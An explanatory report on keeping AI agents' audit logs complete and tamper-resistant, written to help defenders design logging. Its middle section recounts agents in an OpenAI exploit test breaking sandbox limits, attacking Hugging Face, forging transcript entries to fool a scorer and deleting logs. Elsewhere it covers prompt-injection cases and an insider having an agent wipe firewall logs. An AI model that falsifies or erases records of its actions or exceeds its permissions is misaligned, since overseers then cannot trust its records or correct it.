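# Protecting audit logs from the AI agents they record

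## What an audit log records and how it can fail

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or a programming interface, with little human supervision at each step. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or, by some authors, the scaffolding or runtime), sends the model its instructions, reads the reply, runs any tool it requests and adds the output to what the model receives next. The loop repeats until the task ends or the harness reaches a limit.

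Most useful agents also hold credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to whoever holds them. An agent with a shell and a credential can change things that people depend on, and eventually somebody will need to know what it did. An audit log is a time-ordered record of actions that an organisation keeps so that others can later establish what happened. Each entry describes one event. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as an observable occurrence in a computing asset. Security telemetry is the stream of security-relevant events that systems emit and from which organisations make audit logs and alerts.

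The EchoLeak vulnerability shows why investigators need access to an agent's activity logs. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) tried to diagnose the failure from public information but made little progress. Copilot might have mistaken the email's hidden commands for the user's own, or it might have identified them and complied anyway. These faults need different repairs, but distinguishing between them would require the activity logs, which were not public.

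### A sample entry

The running example is a coding agent on a build server, a machine that compiles, tests and packages software. The agent fixes bugs, runs the tests and, when they pass, publishes the new version using a deployment token, a credential that lets its holder replace the software in the live service. The agent and the programs it starts generate 20 events a second for 8 hours, or 576,000 events. These figures and the entry below are illustrative. Nearly all of the events are routine, such as a compiler starting or a test opening a file, but a few, such as each use of the token, matter a great deal.

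| Field | Sample value | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 187,342 | The number rises by one with each event, so a gap points to a missing entry |
| Time | 11:36:07 UTC | Puts events in order and allows comparison with other systems' records |
| Agent identity | build-agent-07, session 3f9c | Separates this agent, in this run, from every other |
| Tool call | deploy | Names the action |
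| Arguments | service: billing; version: 4.8.1; credential: deployment token, value removed | Fixes what the action would affect |
| Result | succeeded, 14 files replaced | Separates an attempt from an accomplished change |

Arguments are easy to leave out of a log entry, but an auditor needs them to tell what an action did. An entry that held only the word "deploy" would look the same for a routine release and a disastrous one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out this gap in a current Internet Engineering Task Force draft standard on agent identity, whose minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. The paper's sample entries, for an agent that emails documents, include the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and the account of the person for whom the agent acts. They also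 include a correlation identifier, which lets an auditor match the agent's entry to other systems' records of the same action.

A log can record much more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the instruction that led to the call, the permission that covered it, the outcome of any policy check, and links from each tool's output to the later decisions that used it. Those links take the most resources to record and search at scale. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every component around it, including the model's written reasoning. Such a log would have settled the EchoLeak question, or at least narrowed it, but it would also hold a large amount of private material.

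Zhao notes that no log field can reveal an event that was never recorded. A sequence number helps only if the event received one.

### The path from event to alert

The audit pipeline is the path a log event takes from the moment of the action to the moment somebody can respond. It has six stages.

1. At capture, a program observes the event and writes an entry for it.
2. Redaction removes or replaces sensitive values, such as the deployment token, and keeps the rest of the entry.
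3. For transport, a collector (a program that gathers events at or near their source) forwards the entries to another machine.
4. Storage holds the entries for a set period, ideally under a log custodian, meaning a person, team or organisation that controls the stored logs and is not the party they describe.
5. Checking tests whether the stored entries are all present and unchanged.
6. Alerting notifies a person when the entries match a worrying pattern, or when they stop arriving.

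Scarfone and Souppaya divide the process differently, into generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of log data. The last stage matters because disposing of log data also removes evidence. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved business customers had agreements under which it stored nothing by default. An investigator who learns of an incident after two months may therefore find that the relevant entries were deleted on schedule, without any fault or wrongdoing.

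Each stage can work only on what the previous stage delivers. If the collector on the build server stops at 11:30, the deployment at 11:36 is missing from the log, even though the storage system keeps running and every entry in it passes its checks. If a redaction filter misses the token, the custodian and everyone with permission to search the logs can read a working credential.

### Four properties and five ways to break them

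An audit log needs completeness, integrity, availability and confidentiality. It is complete if every event in scope has an entry, and it has integrity if each entry is genuine and unchanged. It is available if authorised people can read it when they need to, and confidential if nobody else can read it. Five operations break these properties.

| Operation | Effect | Property lost | On the build server |
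|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress | An event leaves no entry in storage | Completeness | Capture stops for one minute and 1,200 events go unrecorded |
| Alter | An existing entry changes | Integrity | The entry for the deployment now shows an approved version number |
| Delete | An existing entry disappears | Completeness, availability | The entry for 11:36 is gone |
| Forge | An entry appears for an event that never happened | Integrity | The log contains a passing test run that never took place |
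| Read | An unauthorised party sees an entry | Confidentiality | An intruder copies an unredacted token and can now deploy |

An audit log can have integrity, meaning that its entries are genuine, without being complete. People often confuse the two, which causes many problems. Zhao illustrates the difference with a teaching example in which a firm supplies a signed log of its agent's emails. The signature is valid and the log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, the server through which all outgoing mail must pass, recorded four. Every entry in the agent's log may be genuine, and the log may still lack an email. The auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent the fourth email by a route that the log did not cover, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the same account. Financial auditors have long distinguished between whether recorded events occurred and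 whether every event was recorded.

A log can also fail less conspicuously, by becoming unavailable. In the same case, the firm loses one hour of its authorisation server's log while moving data between storage systems, so an auditor can no longer establish whether a person approved an email from that hour. Zhao's verdict for this email is "undecidable", which seems right because a missing record doesn't show that nobody approved it.

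A log can record nearly every event and still miss an important one. One lost minute on the build server is about 0.2 per cent of the day's events, and a log that is 99.999 per cent complete still lacks about six of the 576,000. If one of those six is an unauthorised deployment, the log has failed at its main task. An overloaded network may drop entries anywhere in the stream, but someone who wants to hide an action needs to remove only the entries that show it.

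The properties also conflict with each other. Recording full arguments and outputs makes a log more complete but more dangerous to hold, since they include customer data and, without redaction, live credentials. Extra copies protect availability but give intruders more places to look.

### Where the trouble comes from

An agent sometimes damages its own record without being asked. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes agents that take harmful shortcuts to a goal. Its example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. An agent that clears a log to free disk space would fit the same pattern. The guidance also warns of strategic deception, in which an AI system gives false information or misrepresents its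 actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. Incidents and experiments from 2026 give some idea of how often agents interfere with their records, but a log's designer needs to know only that an agent could do so with the permissions it holds.

An outsider can also steer the agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or an email. The model treats the instructions as part of its task, and the attacker then works with the agent's permissions and under its name. Even a perfect log, which correctly identifies the agent, can therefore lead an investigator to the wrong party. In one scenario from the six agencies, an intruder who has compromised a minor tool uses a purchasing agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did carry out the actions.

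Human insiders can also use an agent to tamper with logs. The agencies imagine an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company machines. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The employee isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, and nothing in the system compares their permissions.

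The last source of failure is ordinary malfunction. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected an argument. These records still looked complete. Dai and colleagues judged that 33 of 365 unaltered records from several harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

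Most of the pipeline's design does not depend on which of these sources is at work. Each damages the log through the same five operations, and a barrier to an operation holds whatever the reason for the attempt. If the agent's account on the build server has no permission to delete stored entries, deletion fails whether the agent is trying to tidy up, following an attacker's instructions or running a faulty clean-up script. Pirch and colleagues build their threat model on this idea. They treat the model as a completely untrusted component, by analogy with an operating system, which has to protect its files however its users behave. This also spares the defender from having to predict the model's behaviour or read its intentions, which nobody can do reliably.

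Agents, administrators and malfunctions can all damage a log, but they differ in which parts of the system they can affect, even where motive is irrelevant. An administrator who controls the storage system can do things that an agent with only a deployment token cannot, so a defence against the agent may not work against the administrator. Malfunctions do not target particular records, so a check that catches random loss can miss a single well-chosen deletion. A designer therefore has to ask what each party could access and plan for selective deletion. The cause also matters after an incident, when someone has to decide whether to retrain a model, close a security hole, discipline an employee or fix a bug.

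### How agents' logs are commonly kept

Operating systems have for decades protected their logs with strict file permissions and append-only settings, which allow new entries but no change or deletion of old ones. Most agents lack these protections. Pirch and colleagues found that most keep a simple log file in JSON, a common text format, and that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite it. They tested four agents of the OpenClaw type, which are open-source assistants that people run on their own machines and extend with third-party code. They were able to tamper with the log file on OpenClaw itself, NemoClaw and IronClaw, even though IronClaw's developers had made security a main design goal. The attempt failed on Nanobot, but Pirch and colleagues had judged that Nanobot also had no log protection, so the failure is weak evidence that its log is safe.

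The test counted an attack as successful if it worked once in up to three attempts. It used recommended default settings where possible, so a careful administrator might do better. It also left out coding agents, on the grounds that their developers control the surrounding environment more tightly, so the three-in-four figure does not carry over directly to the build server. Dai and colleagues partly fill that gap with an audit of sixteen agent frameworks, including several coding tools. In all sixteen, the harness was the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote that as well. Dai and colleagues relied on a language model to read the source code, which could have introduced errors, but it had to quote the file and line behind each verdict, and a second vendor's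 model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

Both studies describe the software as it ships, but an organisation can build its own system around it to capture and store logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence lists the integrity of audit trails as a gap and calls for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems.

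## What AI agents have done to records of their own actions

The most detailed evidence of agents interfering with their own records comes from a security test at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into software: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a more persistent research model kept for internal use. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and tells it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, using only that vulnerability.

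OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation and without open internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside account, appeared the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

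### The outside investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's run, with its tool calls, their results and the model's written reasoning. The investigators also recovered more than 70,000 messages and files from a copy of the agents' message board.

The investigators nearly missed the falsified records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and an early search for deception found no false entries. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying their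 transcripts.

To check how complete this larger collection was, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They traced 93 to an exact action and six to a likely author, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that the collection covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. A timestamp on every log entry, like the one in the sample entry from the build server, would have made these estimates unnecessary.

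### False entries and failed erasures

In a narrow search, at least 20 per cent of the agents in the collection showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser searches, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50 per cent.

Fewer agents succeeded, leaving false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, where the recorded command or result did not match what had happened. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears with a different word as its result. All the false entries found were small tests and easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but could not exclude them. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher than 96, because their search missed some cases they already knew about.

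An agent's record can also become unreliable without tampering. Dai and colleagues documented harness faults that made a similar share of unaltered records misleading, though in a very different setting.

The ability to falsify entries spread quickly. An agent posted the first widely used method on the afternoon of 9 July, and by the end of that day at least 30 transcripts contained false entries. At first the agents could only add false material to a real result, but by 11 July they could replace the result completely. At least a dozen agents helped develop the method and nearly a hundred copied it, so the 96 transcripts represent far fewer than 96 independent discoveries. At least three other agents seem to have found a way to falsify entries independently before the shared method appeared.

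Changing past entries proved much harder. Some agents had already seen a flag obtained by a forbidden route, and a false entry written later could not remove the evidence of that. Many of them tried to edit or delete the earlier material. They changed log files within their reach, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, which a separate mechanism had produced. Several agents worked out that the files they could reach were probably not the ones that mattered, and some deleted them anyway in case it helped. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any agent had altered a past transcript entry by 13 July, the end of the period under investigation.

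This is close to a natural experiment on the effect of access, because the same agents, with the same motive, changed the records they could reach and apparently failed to change the others.

The word "apparently" is needed because a perfect erasure might leave nothing to find. The investigators respond that they would have expected some cases between crude tests and traceless success, but saw none. Their argument is reasonable but applies only up to 13 July. Agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure between then and 19 July, and the investigators had no transcripts from those days.

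The message board has a similar weakness as evidence, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed. They think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered, but they cannot rule it out.

### A scorer that did not exist

The agents first became interested in their transcripts when they faced tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

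Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. However, they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. They therefore set out to make the transcripts show a legitimate success.

The agents worked to falsify transcripts because they wrongly believed the test included this check. OpenAI's version did not include it, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

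Wijk and colleagues found that when the agents' written reasoning explained their interest in tampering, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never a person. Agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but a search of the transcripts for attempts to escape human detection found only rare and weak examples. The clearest were innocent-looking descriptions that agents attached to malicious material sent to Hugging Face. OpenAI likewise reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

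This finding may not hold beyond the July transcripts. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German-language programming wiki as a message board for about two months. The researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, which shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Sharing tips is different from altering records, and the researchers worked from outside OpenAI. But if they are right, some agents did take human readers into account.

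### OpenAI's account

OpenAI also reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from an evaluator. It says none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

OpenAI's assurance is hard to reconcile with 96 transcripts containing false entries. Wijk and colleagues state that agents altered outputs in the transcripts given to the investigators. OpenAI's graders and monitors may have read a different record. Or OpenAI may have meant only attempts to change entries after the fact, in which case the two accounts agree. Neither report settles the matter, and the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Their finding deserves more weight on whether false entries existed, because it includes a count, a method and a worked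 example, while OpenAI gives a general assurance. OpenAI is better placed to know which logs its graders read.

### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate, none of which was about the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty snippets. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

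The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. They write that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

A more serious problem is that the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. That model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand and caught a number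 of errors. They expect that others remain, and could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

This affects the percentages more than the finding that tampering occurred. A model that reads charitably will tend to undercount, so 20 and 7 per cent are probably best treated as minimums. The claim that agents never aimed at human readers is more open to doubt, because it depends on a search finding nothing.

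The investigators also relied on records held by OpenAI, the company under investigation. They could request data but had no direct access to its systems. OpenAI told them the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to contradict this. There was no independent log custodian they could turn to.

The link between OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face has firmer support than the transcripts, which lack comparable evidence, because two organisations held evidence of the link. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials when responding to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server.

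### Missing traces on other people's websites

On 1 October the security firm Asymmetric Security published a second investigation, *Rogue Agents Investigation*. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. They used only public data, so they had far less to work with than the first investigation did. The agents seem to have started with ordinary research, such as looking up Australian health statistics, possibly as part of an evaluation. When they had trouble retrieving the information, they turned to outside services to get round the limits on their web access.

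*OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the firm counted 55 targeted websites and that most of the data collected was public. But Majid and colleagues found that the agents had accessed staging environments, which are test versions of websites, and that some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. The public evidence alone therefore cannot rule out access to sensitive data.

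The report does not establish that this was a cover-up, although press coverage widely described it as one. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* makes the claim in its headline but reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents had acted deliberately. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which relays the Financial Times, the firm's co-founder Pippa Thompson thought it possible that the agents were covering their tracks. The firm could not distinguish this from a side effect of constraints imposed during a test. An agent that cannot open a page directly may use any outside service that will fetch it, and if that service keeps no public history, the trace is lost whether or not the agent intended that.

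The traces in this case were left on other organisations' services, and OpenAI may hold fuller records of the same runs, so the case is weak evidence about how agents treat an operator's audit log. It does show what an investigator loses when the only surviving records are those that happened to stay public.

### Capability, propensity and intent

Claims about what an agent can do to a record (capability), how often it tries under given conditions (propensity), and what it is trying to achieve (intent) need different evidence. People often combine the three when they take these incidents as proof that agents "hide their tracks".

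The July transcripts establish that agents running on these models could write false entries into a record that outside investigators later used as evidence, but not that agents could change past entries. Once one agent had shared a working method, others could copy it quickly instead of discovering it themselves, so a designer should plan for the most capable agent on a shared system rather than the average one.

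The agents' propensity to tamper is much harder to judge. The 7 per cent figure is easy to misuse because the investigators' main set of transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, where methods for tampering were circulating. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all. If the total were 20,000, the 96 known cases would be about 0.5 per cent, but the investigators did not search the transcripts of agents that had not used the board. Both figures describe agents that faced many impossible tasks, often had very large budgets for working on them, and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

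Training probably contributed, because developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results and so makes the behaviour behind them more likely. OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model and found that cheating had increased over the runs that led to the incident. One training task asked an agent to publish a post whose "updated" time had to show a particular date. The agent's tools could not set the time, so it went outside them, gained privileges it was not meant to have and changed the time. Training rewarded this kind of behaviour. The agent was not hiding anything, since the task called for that date, but it learned that it could change an inconvenient record.

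Conditions also make a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under its production harness and instructions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and they measured attacks on infrastructure, not log tampering.

The same conditions can arise in ordinary work. Suppose the coding agent on the build server may publish a new version only when the tests pass, but one broken test can never pass, and an automatic gate reads the agent's log to decide whether it passed. The agent then has much the same reason to falsify its log as the July agents had. An organisation that uses an audit log to grade its agents gives them an incentive to influence what it contains. Keeping this use secret offers little protection, because the July agents reacted to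 a grader they only believed existed.

The July transcripts show that the agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer, since they said so in their reasoning. The investigation did not establish whether they would also deceive a person for some larger purpose. Asymmetric could not determine intent at all, because it had no access to the agents' reasoning. Evidence of intent lies mostly in the internal records that an agent might falsify, but Wijk and colleagues searched for attempts by the July agents to manipulate their written reasoning and found no evidence of any.

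The case for denying agents write access to their logs is the same whether a false entry was meant for a human or a machine, because it misleads a human investigator either way. Even rare tampering in production would justify the restriction if it were concentrated in the runs that somebody will later need to examine. In July, the agents that tried hardest to erase their history were those that had already broken the rules. The restriction also interferes little with agents' work, because an agent seldom needs to rewrite its own log to fix a bug or publish software.

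Access control over stored logs does not solve one of the July problems. The false entries in those 96 transcripts were already false when the system first wrote them, and even the best-protected storage would have preserved them unchanged.

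## Choosing where the record is made

Storage protections cannot correct an entry that was false when it was written, like those in the July 2026 transcripts, or supply a missing one. The log's reliability therefore depends heavily on which part of the system writes the entries.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

When Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a file to answer a question, Microsoft's audit log should show which file it read. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing a product that used the log when he happened to notice that the log sometimes did not show this. He then found that users could also cause the omission deliberately, as he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

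Accounts differ on what was missing. Korman describes an empty log. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event without the file's name, and heise's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. If an entry appeared without the name, an investigator could tell that somebody had used Copilot but not which file it had read.

Microsoft rated the vulnerability "important" and told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August and had no plans to inform customers. Korman later learned that another security researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Organisations that used Copilot before the fix may therefore have gaps in their logs without knowing it. The details of Microsoft's response come mainly from Korman's account of his dealings with the company, although both outlets also report the fault and its repair.

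The log was unreliable because its contents depended on how Copilot behaved while answering. If the file storage system had written its own entry each time it released a file, Copilot's behaviour would not have mattered. That entry should still name both Copilot and the user. Microsoft designed its log to record these reads as Copilot interactions, not as ordinary file accesses by the user, and Korman thinks this is correct because the user did not open the file directly. But an investigator who searches only for ordinary file accesses will miss these reads even when logging works.

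### Six places to record an action

An organisation could record the build server agent's actions at six points. The table lists them in order of distance from the model. The last column assumes that the agent has root access (full administrative control) on the build server but nowhere else.

| Capture point | What it records | What it misses | Who controls it | What an agent with root could affect |
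|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | Stated aims and claimed results | Anything the model omits or gets wrong | The agent | All of it |
| Harness | Instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and results | What programs do once a tool call has started them | The team that runs the agent, or a vendor | All of it if the harness runs on the build server; otherwise, the results it receives |
| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, and whether it allowed them | Reasoning, local commands and calls by other routes | A platform or security team | What it sends and by which route, but not the gateway's entries |
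| Kernel | Programs started, files opened and connections made | Purpose, and effects on other machines | The build server's administrator | Whether tracing runs, and any entries still on the machine |
| Network | Addresses, times and amounts of data | Encrypted contents, and anything that stays on the machine | A network team or cloud provider | The traffic, but not the sensor's entries |
| Receiving service | The credential, the request and the resulting change | Reasons, and attempts that something else blocked | The service's owner | Only what the agent's credentials permit |

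The agent's own report, the summary it writes when it finishes a task, is convenient to read but comes from the party under examination. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not evidence.

The harness has a much fuller record, because every model reply and tool result passes through it. But if the agent runs a script that starts fifty other programs, the harness may record only the command and the text the script prints.

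A harness on the same machine as the agent's tools is also poorly protected. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input, so an attacker who took over the input code would face no further barrier. Moving the harness to another machine protects its entries, but command results still come from the build server. An agent with root there could make a tool return a false result, and the harness would record that result as received.

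A gateway is a server through which an agent's tool calls must pass to reach other systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to send any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.) A gateway can also record the calls it refuses, which never reach the service they were meant for. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want developers to preserve rejected tool calls when investigating an incident.

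The gateway records only the requests that pass through it. If the agent holds the deployment token and can reach the deployment service directly, it can publish software without the gateway recording anything. It is safer to keep the token on the gateway, which adds it to approved requests, so that the agent has no token to use on another route.

Programs open files, start other programs and use the network by making requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, administrators can use eBPF to run small programs inside the kernel that record these requests. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to capture both the system's actions and the agent's network messages before encryption, so an investigator can compare the model's instructions with what the machine did. These records would show the fifty programs that the harness missed.

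*AgentLoupe* (2026) argues that the connection between request and action can still break. An attacker can carry out a malicious action through the operating system's ordinary means of keeping programs running, so that the action can no longer be traced to the model. AgentLoupe tries to preserve the connection by recognising exchanges with the model from inside the kernel and generating identifiers for the chains of actions that follow. This is difficult because the kernel strictly limits the size of eBPF programs, as part of the checks that stop them from crashing the machine.

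Those checks protect the kernel from a faulty tracing program, but an agent with root could still switch the program off. One remedy is to run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and place a sensor outside it. The agent then cannot reach the sensor unless it breaks out of the virtual machine, but the sensor captures less detail about individual programs.

A network sensor captures even less, because most traffic is encrypted. It is most useful for finding connections that have no explanation in the other records. An agent with root access can change what its machine sends, but not what a separate sensor has already recorded.

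The receiving service is usually the best source on what changed. Root access on the build server gives the agent no control over that service beyond what its credentials allow, but a deployment token allows the agent to release new software. If the billing software kept the only log of its releases, the agent could deploy a release that changed how the log worked. The record should therefore come from the deployment service that installs the software, and the token should give no access to that service's code or logs.

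When another company owns the receiving service, it also decides how long to keep the record. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and companies typically keep such logs for 90 days. In a case like that, investigators would have less than a week to save the evidence.

### One release, six entries

Suppose the agent uses its deployment token to publish version 4.8.1 of the billing software, and its request passes through the gateway. The six entries might look like this, with illustrative values. The package fingerprint is a short value computed from the software's contents, so a different package would almost certainly have a different one.

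| Capture point | Entry for the release |
|---|---|
| Agent's own report | "All tests passed, so I published billing 4.8.1." |
| Harness | 11:36:07, session 3f9c, deploy billing 4.8.1, package fingerprint a91f, request 7720, succeeded, 14 files replaced |
| Gateway | 11:36:07, build-agent-07, deploy billing 4.8.1, request 7720, allowed |
| Kernel | 11:36:07, process 4312 read the package file and connected to the gateway |
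| Network | 11:36:07, build server to gateway, 48 MB; 11:36:08, gateway to deployment service, 48 MB |
| Deployment service | 11:36:09, billing deployment token accepted, request 7720, package fingerprint a91f, 14 files replaced |

The entries agree, but each is incomplete. The network entry does not identify the software, and the deployment service has no record of whether the tests passed. Disagreements between entries are often more informative than agreement.

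If the harness recorded a failed test at 11:34, the agent's report is probably wrong. The agent may have misread or misrepresented the result. The harness record would show what the agent received before it decided to publish.

If the harness recorded a successful release but the deployment service has no entry for it, the tool may have returned a false result, the release may have gone to a test system, or the service may have lost its entry. A lost entry is unlikely if network records show that the gateway sent nothing to the deployment service.

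A release that appears in the deployment service's log but not in the harness's log is more alarming. The harness may have failed to record the call, or something may have used the token outside the harness. A kernel entry showing an unexpected program connecting to the deployment service would suggest that the release came from the build server. If neither the build server nor the gateway connected to the service at that time, someone has probably used a copy of the token from another machine, and the organisation should cancel the token at once.

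The entries might also have the same version number but different fingerprints. In that case, the package that went live was not the one the harness recorded. Somebody may have replaced it on the way, or a build script may have rebuilt it after the tests. An auditor who compared only version numbers would miss this.

A missing entry counts as evidence only if that capture point should have recorded the event. The network sensor wouldn't be expected to record a local file deletion, but if it has no record of a 48 MB upload that must have crossed the network, the gap needs an explanation. Software can compare event counts automatically, but a person will usually have to work out why they differ.

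Agreement between records is also weaker evidence when one party could have changed them all. An agent with root on the build server could alter its own report, a harness log on that machine and the kernel trace. Three matching entries from that server may therefore be little stronger evidence than one, whereas a matching entry from the deployment service is much stronger. When choosing capture points, an organisation should count the separate parties that control them rather than the logs.

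### Why both ends are necessary

An agent's reasons can be recorded only near the model, where the harness or the vendor running the model has the instructions, the material the agent read and any written reasoning. The deployment service receives only a valid token and a package to install. It can record the effect reliably because it carries out the change, while the harness usually has only a message reporting that the change succeeded.

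*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* illustrates the problem with a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A check on the email tool can read the recipient's address but has no access to the invitation that prompted the message. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, which might be legitimate. Only a check with access to the whole task and the source of each piece of information can detect that the invitation prompted the email. But an agent may bypass that check, so the email service also needs its own.

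The example is a thought experiment about blocking actions, but the same limits apply to recording them. A log made at the email service would show a correctly authorised email. An investigator would need the harness record to learn that the user never asked for the email.

This affects how an organisation classifies an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. If a malicious instruction caused the unauthorised release on the build server, the release was not a control incident. The deployment service's entry would be identical either way, so only a record of what the agent had read could show whether such an instruction caused the release.

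Investigators cannot rely on rerunning an agent to find out what it did, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop identified this as an obstacle to forensic work. The workshop also found that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection or changes in a model's behaviour. Its participants wanted better records of agents' reasoning.

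Written reasoning is limited as evidence, though, because the model produces it and may leave out what actually drove a decision. Reasoning that describes a plan to publish untested software is strong evidence that the agent had such a plan, but reasoning that doesn't mention one is much weaker evidence that it had none. The material the agent read and the calls it made are more reliable evidence, provided that the harness recorded them correctly.

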